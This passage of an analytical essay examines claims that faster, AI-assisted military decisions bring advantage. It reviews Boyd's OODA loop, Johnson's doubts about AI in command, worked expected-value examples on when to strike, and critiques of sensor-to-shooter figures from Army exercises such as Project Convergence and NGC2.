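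Stephen Robinson's critical book *The Blind Strategist* (2021) repeats the story that the loop came from Korea. Brown and Osinga complain that he leaves Boyd's own account, that it came from flight tests, to an endnote. They are right about the origin, but it matters less than they suggest, since an idea from flight tests needs as much independent support as one from Korea. Osinga acknowledges that Boyd used, or cherry-picked, historical cases to support patterns he had already seen in air combat, and that he relied on secondary sources with biases of their own. The German witnesses are a particular concern. Blumentritt wrote in 1947, after Germany had lost the war, and had an obvious interest in presenting its command methods as excellent. Quick decisions may still have helped the Germans, but Boyd's briefings are poor evidence of how much.

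### Boyd on the giant command system

Boyd opened the 1987 briefing with a list of recent American failures, including the evacuation of Saigon, the Nifty Nugget mobilisation exercise, and the 1980 attempt to rescue hostages in Iran, which ended at a landing site called Desert One. He said the institutional response was to ask for more and better sensors, communications, computers, displays, satellites and fusion centres, "all tied into one giant fully informed, fully capable" system. He thought this approach treated hardware as the solution, and proposed to begin instead with what people can do without explicit instructions.

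This passage is uncomfortable for anyone who cites Boyd in support of JADC2, because the department now wants to buy or connect nearly every item in it. Price's complaint that Boyd undervalued such sensors is fair for the opening slide, but Boyd is more moderate later in the briefing.

Boyd's longest example, taken from the historian Martin van Creveld, is General Yashayahu Gavish, an Israeli commander in the June 1967 war. Gavish spent most of his time visiting units, because he saw no alternative to looking into a subordinate's eyes. He also had a radio network linking him with his three divisional commanders, a staff who listened to the divisions' communications around the clock, aerial reconnaissance, and officers in half-tracks who followed two of the divisions and reported back. By listening in himself, he once corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming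 at a subordinate's headquarters. Boyd presented this arrangement as a model. It gave Gavish several independent ways of checking what he heard, some of which depended on the best electronics he could get.

The rest of the briefing gives a more useful test for a network than the opening slide does. Boyd says that direction should be evident to everyone, while assessment of what is happening should be invisible and should not interfere with operations. By the end he prefers "leadership" and "appreciation" to "command" and "control", because he associates the older terms with rigid direction from the top. JADC2 could pass part of this test. If vehicles report their own fuel and position automatically, a general can follow them without interrupting their crews for hourly reports. But JADC2 would fail the test if the general used the same information to move individual vehicles.

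Boyd's preference for implicit understanding is harder to reconcile with the programme. He wanted commanders and subordinates to share so much experience that little needed saying, which would make the force quicker and harder for opponents to read. Such a force would also lose less when an enemy jams its network. JADC2 mainly improves the movement of explicit data. The department also asks for mission command, which Boyd would have approved of, but people acquire shared experience through years of exercises and postings together, not through a data standard. Boyd also warned against explicit internal arrangements that hinder contact with the outside world. The bundled authorities proposed in 2022 would be such an arrangement if software carried out the response, but not if an officer on the spot could still act on what he saw.

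The 1987 briefing therefore counts against the belief that connecting sensors and fusing their data will repair a force whose people don't understand or trust one another. It gives no reason to reject sensors or data fusion themselves.

### Whether automating the loop automates orientation

*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) draws on Boyd to argue against relying on AI in command. Johnson thinks AI cannot effectively, reliably or safely complement people in understanding the strategic environment, let alone replace them. Software can process observations and make predictions, but observations mean little without the context that orientation provides. He adds that opponents in war react, so patterns from past data may fail at the worst moment. Commanders also have to interpret intentions, law and moral duty, which Johnson regards as intrinsically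 human work.

He writes that automation is generally an asset when the information is good and the judgments are precise and fairly predictable. These conditions hold for calculating where an incoming missile will be in ten seconds, but not for deciding whether its launch was an accident or the start of a war.

Johnson doubts that armies could leave tactical decisions to software and reserve strategic ones for people, because machine predictions will blend into human judgments and small actions can have large consequences. He borrows an argument from the sociologist Charles Perrow about complex, tightly coupled systems, in which parts interact in unexpected ways and one event quickly sets off the next. People then have little time to notice a fault and recover. Misidentifying a drone on a border, for instance, is a tactical error that can become a strategic one when the other government responds.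 Johnson concludes that wider use of AI makes human involvement more important at every level.

His claim about what AI can do has aged less well than the rest. He published it in July 2022, some months before ChatGPT made general-purpose language models widely available, and he had in mind narrow systems that had succeeded at making predictions in largely predictable settings. Current models can read a pile of reports in several languages, point out contradictions, propose rival explanations and draft plans for a situation that nobody prepared them for. In Boyd's terms this is analysis and synthesis, which are part of orientation. In the warship example, a model could compare the radar track with the airline timetable and tell the officer that the two match. It is no longer reasonable to say that software cannot usefully complement people in this work. But good performance on ordinary tasks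 doesn't show that it can do so reliably against an enemy who is trying to mislead it.

Even an excellent model cannot supply other parts of orientation. A good summary doesn't give a colonel and a captain the years of shared experience that would let each predict what the other will do. Boyd wanted a common orientation to grow among people with different skills and points of view, who could catch one another's mistakes. If every headquarters uses the same model, they will probably come to share a picture that may resemble this orientation, but they may also make the same mistake together, and an enemy who learns how the model interprets events could predict all of them at once. Using several models, or asking one model to argue against itself, would reduce this problem, though by how much is uncertain. The commander also remains legally responsible, however capable the software becomes.

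Keeping orientation human while machines do the observing is further complicated because, in Boyd's diagram, orientation guides observation. Software that selects which images or reports an officer sees is already applying a view of what matters, derived from its training data and its designers' choices. A system trained on past attacks may put the radar track at the top of the screen and leave out the timetable. Automating observation therefore automates part of orientation, before there is any decision to review. Johnson's warning about the blurred line between prediction and judgment still applies despite progress in AI, and better models may make it more pressing because people will have fewer reasons to check what the software left out.

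### What writers of doctrine can claim on Boyd's authority

Doctrine writers can fairly cite Boyd for the view that time matters in relation to the enemy, and that a force gains by compressing its own time and stretching out the enemy's. They can also cite him in support of quick tactical action, surprise, and letting subordinates act on their own initiative. He supports a version of premise 4, that acting before the enemy can adjust gains the initiative, as long as the action leaves the enemy with a false or outdated picture. A faster strike doesn't get a force inside the enemy's loop if the enemy expected it and prepared for it.

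Boyd's work does not support the claim that faster decisions are better, or the use of the time between a sensor's report and a shot to measure who is ahead. Nor does it support premise 2, that AI can speed up a commander's decisions without making them worse. Boyd never examined AI decision support, and the speed he valued came largely from people whose training and mutual trust made many explicit decisions unnecessary. A programme that saves time by reducing the effort commanders put into understanding a situation cuts the part of the loop he considered most important.

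Even an accurate citation of Boyd shows only what he thought. He did not test the loop against cases chosen in advance, and his defenders concede that his history was selective. If the department wants to show that quicker decisions win battles, it needs to compare faster and slower forces under similar conditions, including cases where the faster side lost.

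## When faster decisions help and when they do not

Advocates of JADC2 expect a force to gain the initiative by acting before the enemy can adjust (premise 4), and to win campaigns by keeping it (premise 5). Some military tasks require speed because their deadlines are short and waiting would reveal little. Many of the decisions a general makes do not fit this description.

### Tasks with short deadlines

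A crew defending an air base against a ballistic missile has a few minutes at most to respond. The radar track already shows what is coming and roughly where it will land, and an interceptor launched too late will miss no matter how certain the crew is.

Counter-battery fire, in which artillery shoots back at enemy guns, is similar. A radar follows the shells in flight, a computer traces their path back to the gun, and the artillery returns fire. The enemy gunners drive away as soon as they can, so the gun's computed location becomes less useful with every minute. Mobile missile launchers that come out of hiding only to fire are also fleeting targets, but they are harder to identify.

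Speed can also help on a much larger scale. Meilinger (2017), in *Time in War*, points out that coalition aircraft struck 152 separate targets in Iraq in the first 24 hours of the 1991 air campaign, more than the American Eighth Air Force struck in its first year over Europe in the Second World War. Meilinger, a retired Air Force colonel, thinks one could reasonably say that Iraq lost the war that day, because the strikes cut Saddam Hussein off from his forces and he never recovered. But the coalition had had about five months to prepare, and its aircraft were carrying out a plan that its staff had made slowly.

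Meilinger also describes Napoleon waiting too long at Borodino, outside Moscow, in September 1812. Napoleon held back some of his best troops, saying that "nothing is clear yet" and that his battle would begin in two hours. By then the battle was already decided, and the Russian army survived to fight again. Napoleon had a sensible reason to wait, but the opportunity passed before he learned enough to use it.

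### A worked example of waiting

Suppose a sensor picks up what may be a missile launcher at the edge of a town. In this imaginary case, an officer who decides after one minute is right 70% of the time, and the target is still there 95% of the time. After ten minutes of further checks, the officer is right 90% of the time, but the target is still there only 80% of the time. A correct strike scores +1 and a wrong one scores −1. If the target has gone, the officer holds fire and scores 0.

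The expected score is the chance that the target is still there, multiplied by the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong:

- **After one minute:** 0.95 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.38
- **After ten minutes:** 0.80 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.64

Waiting wins, even though it lets four times as many targets escape. Changing one assumption at a time gives different results:

| Assumption | Score after 1 minute | Score after 10 minutes |
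|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Only 30% of targets remain after 10 minutes | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| A wrong strike scores −5 | −0.76 | 0.32 |
| An escaped target scores −2 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Software raises accuracy after 1 minute to 90% | 0.76 | 0.64 |

If only 30% of targets remain after the extra checks, the faster strike has the higher expected value. The two choices have equal expected value when just under half remain, because the checks roughly double the expected value of a strike on a target that is still there.

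When a wrong strike scores −5, the early strike is worse than never firing, which scores zero. The officer would need to be more than 83% sure for any strike to be worthwhile. Waiting would score 0.12 even if 70% of the targets escaped in the meantime, so it would still be the better choice.

The original scoring undervalues speed because it treats an escaped launcher as harmless. If the launcher might later fire at a city, the officer should count that too, and a penalty of 2 is enough to make the early strike slightly better. In practice, there may be civilians beside the target and others within the missile's range. The officer can't use the arithmetic to decide how to weigh one group against the other.

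The last row is the best argument for AI decision support. Software that makes an officer as accurate after one minute as after ten removes the reason to wait. The benefit comes from the accuracy, because software that delivered only the original 70% accuracy instantly, with every target still in place, would raise the score from 0.38 to just 0.40.

The best moment to act therefore depends on how fast accuracy grows, how fast the opportunity decays and how much harm an error does. *Timing decisions as the next frontier for collective intelligence* (Kao, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar result for animals deciding when to migrate or flee. Gathering information improves the decision at first and then makes it worse, because the best moment may already have passed, and acting too early is often not as harmful as acting too late, or the reverse. An animal that flees too early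 misses some food, while one that flees too late gets eaten. Unequal harms also favour a quick launch against an incoming missile, but patience when a building may be full of civilians.

A good rule for strikes would set the level of confidence an officer needs before acting, rather than a fixed wait of ten minutes. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald studied when to stop gathering information. As *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) explains his result, a person who can get information fairly easily should act at once if already confident either way, and otherwise keep gathering it. Deciding whether to strike a launcher alone in a desert might therefore take thirty seconds, and deciding about one beside a block of flats might take an hour.

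This also makes a headquarters' own records easy to misread. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) points out that people who choose when to stop gathering information may be most accurate when they are quickest, because they stop early on the easy cases. Psychologists have observed this pattern under normal conditions, but when they rewarded people for speed, the quicker decisions were less accurate. Even if a staff's fastest decisions had been its best, a general could not conclude that hurrying the others would improve them.

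An advocate of speed can fairly object that the worked example assumes a longer look improves accuracy. An enemy with nine extra minutes might put out decoys or jam the sensor, which would reduce accuracy. Waiting helps only while the information is still improving, and commanders have to guess how long that will be. But the objection doesn't establish a general preference for speed, because it depends on the same three quantities.

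### Acting before the feedback arrives

Making decisions faster than their results come back can cause errors. For example, an artillery observer sees a shell land 400 metres short and tells the gun crew to add 400. The next shell takes most of a minute to arrive. If he gives another order before it lands, he has still seen only the first crater, so he adds 400 again. Both orders are reasonable given what he can see, but the third shell lands 400 metres too far.

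A headquarters can over-correct in the same way with brigades. Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote, then the US Air Force's strategy chief, raised the problem at a 2020 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Adapting to Shorter Time Cycles in the United States Air Force* (2021). He noted that Boyd had emphasised feedback, and suggested that it might be worth trading some speed for feedback and adaptation. He thought speed might not be the best way to defeat China, and that the future art of command might lie in knowing when to move quickly and when to move slowly. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer criticised the OODA loop on related grounds and revised it to include the delays in a command system. Without those delays, according to *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021), the model makes speed look too much like the aim.

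Better sensors can make some feedback faster as well. An observer with a drone over the target can correct his fire sooner, and JADC2 could bring similar improvements to larger units. Hinote accepted that with feedback at the right level, a competition could develop in which faster is better. But no sensor can speed up feedback that depends on the enemy. A commander who bombs a railway may need a week to learn whether the troops at the front are running short of shells, and he won't find out any sooner by bombing a second railway the next morning.

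A mathematical model illustrates Boyd's warning that speed can disrupt one's own side. Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling*, simulate two forces, Blue and Red, each with 21 decision-makers. Each decision-maker goes round a decision cycle, which the model represents as a point moving round a circle, and tries both to stay in step with colleagues and to keep ahead of the enemy. Losses follow Lanchester's equations, a classic model of combat in which each side loses strength at a rate proportional to the enemy's strength and effectiveness. The organisational part of a force's effectiveness is

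Ω = O × (1 + sin Δ) / 2

where O runs from 0 (its members are completely out of step) to 1 (they are all in step), and Δ is its average lead over the enemy. A lead is therefore worth nothing to a force whose own members are out of step. In one simulated battle, both sides tried harder to get ahead as their losses mounted. Red concentrated so much on staying ahead of Blue that its members fell out of step with one another, and its effectiveness collapsed.

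The model can't show that being ahead wins battles, because its formula assumes that being ahead helps. It also can't show how often real headquarters break down in this way. It is useful for showing that two reasonable aims can conflict even when nobody has bad information. An advocate of JADC2 could also take some encouragement from the results, because Red had the better-connected network and won over a much wider range of conditions in another version, where losses weakened each side's effort to stay ahead.

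### The half-beat and the enemy who expects a quick response

In *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (The Strategy Bridge, 2020), Canadian officer Alastair Luft makes the best-known argument that timing matters more than speed. When a boxer throws a jab and then a cross, each punch is a beat and the short interval between them is a half-beat. The boxer has finished one action and not begun the next, so an opponent who strikes then can break the boxer's rhythm. Luft thinks commanders should look for these moments, and that a commander who simply decides as fast as possible loses touch with what the enemy is doing.

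He takes two ways to create such a moment from the martial artist Bruce Lee. A fighter can act slowly until the opponent gets used to the pace, then accelerate. Or he can start at a normal or quick pace and delay the final blow until the opponent has committed himself and is out of position.

Operation Bolo, an American air ambush over North Vietnam in January 1967, shows how a force can exploit an enemy's prompt response. North Vietnamese MiG pilots preferred to attack F-105s loaded with bombs and avoided the F-4 fighters that escorted them. Colonel Robin Olds therefore had his F-4 pilots imitate F-105s by using the same routes, speeds, altitudes, call signs and jamming equipment. The North Vietnamese sent up 12 MiGs. According to Meilinger, the Americans claimed to have shot down seven of them without losing an aircraft. The North Vietnamese controllers had reacted promptly to a radar picture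 that usually meant F-105s, and a faster reaction would only have brought the MiGs into the trap sooner.

Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, draws on Luft to make the same point about software, warning that an emphasis on rapid action may increase the harm from compromised observations. Someone has to notice when the observations are wrong, and Aberman argues in *Human Judgment is the Artificial Intelligence Edge* that experienced officers are valuable because they can recognise when a situation doesn't fit the model. He runs an AI company with an interest in selling this idea, but Bolo is a good example of such a situation.

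Deliberation does not reliably protect against deception, because an enemy can deceive a slow commander too. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allied deception plan Fortitude encouraged the Germans to expect the main attack elsewhere. Slightly East of New's *A few thoughts on “Speed versus Quickness”* recounts that Hitler heard of the landings at about noon and did not release his tanks until some time that afternoon. The best protection against both kinds of deception is probably an independent check, such as a second type of sensor or a pilot's eyes. This takes some time, but less than general caution does.

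Luft's examples vary in quality. A strong one is Germany's Schlieffen Plan of 1914, which required a quick victory over France before Russia could mobilise. The Russians moved sooner than the Germans expected, and speed couldn't make up for the plan's lack of flexibility. A weaker example is the 2019 drone attack on Saudi oil facilities, which briefly stopped half of Saudi Aramco's production shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Luft suggests that the timing may have mattered more than the physical damage. But many things affect what investors will pay for an oil company, and the attack might have had much the same effect in another month.

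Plans that depend on good timing can also be fragile. In August 1943 the Eighth Air Force planned for one group of bombers to draw up the German fighters on its way to Regensburg, so that a second group could reach Schweinfurt while the fighters refuelled. Fog delayed the second group by more than three hours. By then the fighters were ready again, and the Eighth Air Force lost 60 bombers that day. The plan aimed at what Luft calls a half-beat, and it failed because it depended on exact timing.

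In 2020 Luft wrote that the key to disrupting an opponent lay in acting at the right time, "not in acting faster". Luft (2023), in *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat*, is more moderate, saying that disrupting an opponent involves acting at the right time as much as acting faster. The later view is more convincing because, as he had already conceded, a commander needs speed to notice an opening, think through the options and exploit it before it closes. Premise 4 is therefore right that the ability to act quickly helps a force gain the initiative, but wrong if it means that a force should use that ability at every opportunity.

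### When movement takes longer than the decision

Even if Hitler had released his tanks at noon on D-Day, they might not have done much better, because they would have driven towards the beaches in daylight under Allied air attack. *Slightly East of New* concludes that we can only guess at the result.

A faster decision has little effect when movement and supply take most of the time. A brigade that needs two hours to decide and ten to get into position takes twelve hours. Halving the decision time saves one hour, or about 8%, while halving the movement time would save five. On the second day at Gettysburg in 1863, General Robert E. Lee had already decided on a coordinated attack when James Longstreet's corps took the wrong road. It arrived several hours late, and the Confederates attacked piecemeal. A quicker decision by Lee might have let Longstreet start earlier, but it would not have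 prevented the wrong turn.

This objection is much weaker when a weapon is already within range. If an armed aircraft is circling over a launcher, approval may account for most of the delay, and faster approval can decide whether the strike succeeds. Better command systems can also help with movement, by reporting a blocked road or revealing a supply problem early, as they did for the planners at Central Command. So premise 3, that faster decisions bring earlier effects on the enemy, holds where decision time is the bottleneck. An air-defence battery will usually gain more from faster decisions than an armoured division.

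### Fast battles and long wars

In September 1950 General Douglas MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, a port far behind North Korean lines where the tides allowed only three hours for an assault. The landing surprised the defenders, and the North Korean army fled north. MacArthur then hurried his forces after it. Luft says this haste drew China into the war, and several defeats followed in November and December. A slower advance to the Chinese border might have provoked China just as much. If so, the decision to go that far was more at fault than the pace, and moving quickly did not correct it.

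Cavanaugh (2021), in *The Weakness of OODA*, argues more generally against treating strategy as the sum of tactical successes. He writes that the coalition's ground forces needed only 100 hours to defeat Iraq in 1991, but that few people would call Western efforts in Iraq over the following three decades successful. He adds that Napoleon's victories helped create the alliance that defeated him. He also points out that autocracies such as North Korea can strike without persuading anyone first, yet don't get everything they want.

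Some of these examples are weak evidence against speed. The 1991 coalition set out to expel Iraq from Kuwait, and it succeeded. The later failures came largely in other wars with other aims. North Korea struggles because it is poor and isolated, and advocates of JADC2 are mainly concerned with opponents of comparable strength. But Napoleon is a real problem for premise 5, because he held the initiative in campaign after campaign while his successes gave other states more reason to unite against him.

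Slowness can also do strategic harm. Meilinger argues that the gradual escalation of American bombing in Vietnam threw away the shock that air power can produce. The bombing may have been too slow to frighten North Vietnam's leaders, but a sudden campaign would not necessarily have made them abandon the war in the South. Greenwood and Hoffman, in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, generally admire Boyd and favour manoeuvre, but they accept that battles of attrition are sometimes unavoidable. In such battles, reserves and production may matter more than the next quick decision.

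A better reply from advocates of speed, similar to O'Shaughnessy's, is that quick action by the lower ranks can give senior leaders more time to think. Richard Hallion, an adviser at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, made this argument at the National Academies workshop. General Joseph Dunford, while chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also wanted speed to give senior leaders room for high-quality decisions, according to a different essay in The Strategy Bridge. Hinote had doubts about the Army's version of this idea, wondering whether automation would give commanders time back and whether they would use it well.

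Dunford and Hallion at least value speed for how it helps judgment. An article in Small Wars Journal goes further and proposes measuring speed by how quickly a force achieves the nation's aims, which may require slower movement in the field. Premise 5 is easier to defend in this form. A force that keeps the initiative will probably do better in a campaign whose aims it can achieve, but commanders can't work out those aims by deciding faster.

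### Evidence from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the obvious source of evidence because both armies use many drones and sensors. One unnamed observer told Army Technology that decision cycles in heavy fighting had fallen to about five minutes at the tactical level and 30 minutes at the operational level, and that this was common on both sides. If that is correct, a difference in decision speed can't explain an advantage for either army, though an army that still took an hour might well lose. Both conclusions are weakly supported because they rest on a single anonymous estimate.

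The best recent case for speed is about adaptation over weeks. Honcharuk, a former Ukrainian prime minister, argues in *Time Domain* (2026) that the winning side is the one that turns battlefield experience into new tactics and equipment before the enemy can respond. He distinguishes this from tempo. In his view, a unit that updates its technology and tactics every six weeks will outperform one that does so once a year, even if it has fewer people and resources. He would judge a decision by how long the enemy takes to counter it. By that standard, spending a month on a tactic that works for half a year is better than spending a day on one that works for a week.

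Honcharuk reports that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces make up roughly 2% of its defence forces and inflict more than 30% of Russian losses. These figures don't isolate the effect of fast adaptation. Drone units can strike from a distance while infantry hold the line, and they might cause a large share of the losses even if they updated their tactics less often. His two detailed cases, the Nemesis brigade and a National Guard unit called Lasar's Group, are both successes. Testing his theory would also require cases of units that adapted quickly and still failed. He helped to build Nemesis, and he has a commercial interest in armies replacing their equipment often because he chairs a company that makes autonomous systems.

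His general point is still plausible, and the American LUCAS drone offers some support for it. The United States deployed LUCAS, which according to Honcharuk its engineers had copied from a captured Iranian Shahed-136 because American development was too slow to keep up. Faster strike approvals would not have closed that gap in development speed.

Other accounts from Ukraine give more weight to the people making the decisions. Fortune (2022) reported in October that people close to the Russian defence ministry had recognised from early in the war that Ukraine's more devolved command was efficient. Russian military bloggers described how small, mobile Ukrainian units disoriented Russian troops by attacking from behind. This supports premise 4, since the attackers acted before the Russians could work out what was happening. But much of their speed seems to have come from subordinates who could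 act without asking permission, as mission command intends, and surprise also contributed.

John Spencer, a retired Army officer who studies urban warfare, told Military Times that cohesion matters most to a unit's effectiveness and that speed alone is not enough. Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander, said that someone on the ground who understands the terrain and the people is more valuable than any video feed. He warned that a commander's picture of the situation can become inaccurate within minutes. Modern War Journal (2026), published at West Point, warned in its introduction to an issue partly about Ukraine that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk".

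These are the opinions of experienced people, and they fit the reports of junior leaders who had to decide alone after Russian jamming cut their links, but none is backed by a measured comparison. Cohesive units may also decide faster, as Boyd thought, so even good data on decision times would not easily separate the effect of speed from that of cohesion.

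## Sensor-to-shooter time as a measure of advantage

To show that linking its sensors and weapons has made it faster, the Army usually cites sensor-to-shooter time, which runs from detecting a target to assigning a weapon or firing it. This is easier to measure than cohesion or judgment, which have no agreed measures, but even an accurate time doesn't show whether the force hit the right target. Published times also rarely cover the same steps, and most come from exercises in which the Army measured its own system.

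### Where the clock starts and stops

Sensor-to-shooter time may be measured from when a sensor collects data, software detects something in the data, an analyst identifies the object, or an officer nominates it as a target. The measurement may end when the staff assign a weapon, a commander approves the strike, the crew fires, or the shell lands.

Suppose a drone photographs a missile launcher at 10:00. Software flags it at 10:02, and an analyst confirms at 10:12 that it is a launcher. The staff nominate it as a target at 10:15 and assign a howitzer at 10:16. The commander approves at 10:21, the howitzer fires at 10:23 and the shell lands at 10:24. The unit could truthfully report a sensor-to-shooter time of one minute, from nomination to assignment, or 24 minutes, from photograph to impact. If it used the longer measure for its old system and the shorter one for its new system, it would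 appear to have saved 23 minutes even if the new system were no faster.

### Project Convergence 2020

The best-known claim is that the Army cut sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds at Project Convergence 2020, the first in a series of Army demonstrations, held at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes one engagement. Satellites photographed the battleground and sent the images to a ground station in Washington state, where an AI system called Prometheus picked out targets. A second program, FIRESTORM, recommended a long-range cannon, which fired at a target 40 kilometres away after operators approved the choice.

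According to C4ISRNET, the Army measured the time from the collection of sensor data to the order to engage, which depended on the quality of the network and the number of hops the data had to make. For the same series of tests, Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds* reports General Murray's figure of "less than 20 seconds", measured up to the moment the artillery opened fire. Roque's *Lessons learned*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, calls the 20 seconds a "decision-making cycle". All of these measures leave out the flight of the shell, which probably takes more than a minute over 40 kilometres and would have made the figure much less striking.

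The starting figure is also uncertain. Developers told Fox News that the Army had gone from "as much as" 20 minutes to "as little as" 20 seconds "in some cases", which compares the slowest old time with the fastest new one. Typical times may also have improved a great deal, but the two extremes aren't enough to work out by how much.

Some of the time saved came from changes in procedure. FIRESTORM checked that two weapons weren't firing at the same target, a job that operators otherwise did by telephone. Target coordinates also no longer had to pass through higher headquarters on their way to the weapon, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's Project Convergence 2020 Is the Future of War*. Eliminating the telephone call is a clear gain. Bypassing headquarters does no harm if the staff there only forwarded the coordinates, but it removes a check if one of them would have known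 that a friendly patrol had just moved into the area.

The Army produced the 20-second figure itself, under easy conditions. It planned the demonstrations around two sensors, two shooters and two targets, according to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*, so participants knew there was something to find. Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* describes a room full of senior officers watching. C4ISRNET mentions no attempt to jam the network, and Murray spoke of jamming as a problem for future wars. He also called the technologies "very immature" and said people were recoding the software every night.

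Roque, who watched the demonstration, thought the Army had "seemingly achieved" its 20 seconds, but also reported several misfires, which led people there to ask whether the network was at fault. A misfire has no sensor-to-shooter time, so it is left out of the average unless someone decides how to count it. An Army official told C4ISRNET that Prometheus's accuracy was still improving, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to confirm what it had found. Officials gave no error rate with the 20-second figure. The demonstration is good evidence that software can pass a target from a satellite to a gun in seconds when everything works, but only a weak guide to how the system would perform in battle.

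### Scarlet Dragon and the 2,000 staff of 2003

The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, developed its use of the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the corps had matched the performance of the targeting cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had a reputation as the most efficient in American military history. The corps did this with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 for the 2003 cell.

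The comparison covers staff numbers and doesn't give a time for either cell. Probasco relied on interviews with people involved in the programme and a visit to one development exercise, and she deliberately left out operational details of the system, so she doesn't explain how the corps measured equal performance. The two numbers may also count different groups. If the 2,000 included everyone who collected and processed intelligence for the cell, a fair modern count would include the people who do that work now, and perhaps some of the engineers from the 21 or more companies that helped build the software. The saving might still be very large. But the 2003 cell was hunting an enemy who could hide and shoot back, while the exercises progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco doesn't report whether anyone attacked the network during them.

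*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for the claim that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. However, 100 is the ratio of 2,000 people to 20, so it measures labour rather than time. The claim is a passing remark in a paper about something else, but it shows how easily a saving in labour can be misreported as a saving in time. Wartime claims from 2026 that targeting was cut from days or hours to minutes need the same care.

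Other figures measure throughput, the number of targets a staff can handle in a given period. Central Command told GAO that the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours had risen tenfold. Members of the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting team processed 55 targets a day in support of a real operation, and officials thought that advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. If each of 5,000 targets needed ten minutes of one person's attention, the corps would need about 104 people working eight-hour shifts each day. It would have to add staff or spend much less than ten minutes on most targets.

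According to Probasco, Army leaders also want firing units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 shared this work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if two people had to look at every target. That is enough time to reject a picture of a tractor, but very little to find out who is inside a house.

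### The Army's trials of 2025 and 2026

The Army is replacing its older command systems with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes NGC2 as four layers: communications links, computing hardware, a common source of data, and the applications soldiers use. The 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions have tested prototypes.

The 4th Division came close to a proper comparison in September 2025 at Ivy Sting 1, an exercise in Colorado. Its artillery fired with the new software alongside the old system, which the Army began fielding in 1995. *'It's about lethal formations'* (Heininger, 2025), an Army article, quotes soldiers who found the new software easier to use, but gives no times for either system. The soldiers had received the software only that week, so a published comparison might have understated its eventual benefit. The Army left jamming for later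 exercises. By early 2026 the division was practising against jammers and had gone from one networked artillery system to six, according to Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026).

In Hawaii, the 25th Division fired a fully digital mission that began with a forward observer, a soldier who reports targets to the guns. The U.S. Army's *Two divisions team up to transform the Army* claims that the prototype "dramatically shortens" the sensor-to-shooter timeline. If the timeline starts with the observer's report, it leaves out the time the observer needed to find and recognise the target. Lockheed Martin's *Surging Ahead with Speed to Meet Next Generation Command and Control* claims that the company's work with the same division showed how AI can compress the kill chain "from minutes to seconds". That phrase could apply to almost any choice of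 when to start and stop timing.

The hardest test came in July 2026, when about 10,000 soldiers of the 4th Division spent ten days in the Mojave Desert against a dedicated opposing force. Captain Nicole Drago, a fire control officer, had told DVIDS, the military's media service, that her brigade would test the digital chain from sensor to shooter there. The Army announced afterwards that NGC2 had shortened the kill chain and let soldiers attack more targets in less time, but it published no times with the announcement (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026).

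DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) draws on a reporter's four days at the exercise. Soldiers liked the live tracking of friendly positions and some of the AI applications. They also described overheating hardware, fairly frequent connection problems and applications that didn't show all the data they needed. Some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called the system "ready, but not done". Army Secretary Dan Driscoll was less cautious, saying that victory goes to whoever gets most quickly from detecting a target, through processing the data, to striking it.

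The Army has published a precise sensor-to-shooter time for its simple 2020 demonstration but not for the exercise that most resembled a war. It may have good reasons for secrecy about a system it is about to field. But outsiders can't use the 2020 figure to judge how NGC2 performs against an active opponent when antennas overheat.

### What a faster decision saves

Murray divided the Army's task into four steps: "Detect, decide, deliver and assess", according to Defense Daily. Leave assessment aside for the moment, and take a strike in which the force needs 20 minutes to sense the target, 30 to decide and 60 to deliver the effect, perhaps because an aircraft has to fly to the area. The strike takes 110 minutes. Software then cuts the decision to one minute. How impressive this looks depends on the clock:

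| What the clock covers | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 30 min | 1 min | 97% |
| Sensing and decision | 50 min | 21 min | 58% |
| Sensing, decision and delivery | 110 min | 81 min | 26% |

All three rows describe the same improvement. If the decision takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of the old one. Here *p* is 30/110 and *s* is 30, so the new total is about 74% of the old one. This formula, known in computer science as Amdahl's law, limits the possible gain, since even an instant decision would leave 80 of the original 110 minutes.

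If an armed drone is already overhead and can strike in two minutes, the same change cuts the total by 56%, from 52 minutes to 23, because the decision is then the bottleneck.

Timing one strike can also understate the benefit of faster decisions, because targets may have to queue. An officer who takes 30 minutes over each decision can approve two strikes an hour, while one who takes a minute can approve 60. But if the force has ten aircraft and each can deliver one strike an hour, it will carry out only ten, and the other 50 approvals will wait and become outdated. The officer could take six minutes over each decision without delaying any aircraft, but a headquarters that looked only at its decision time would not notice this.

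### What the clock leaves out

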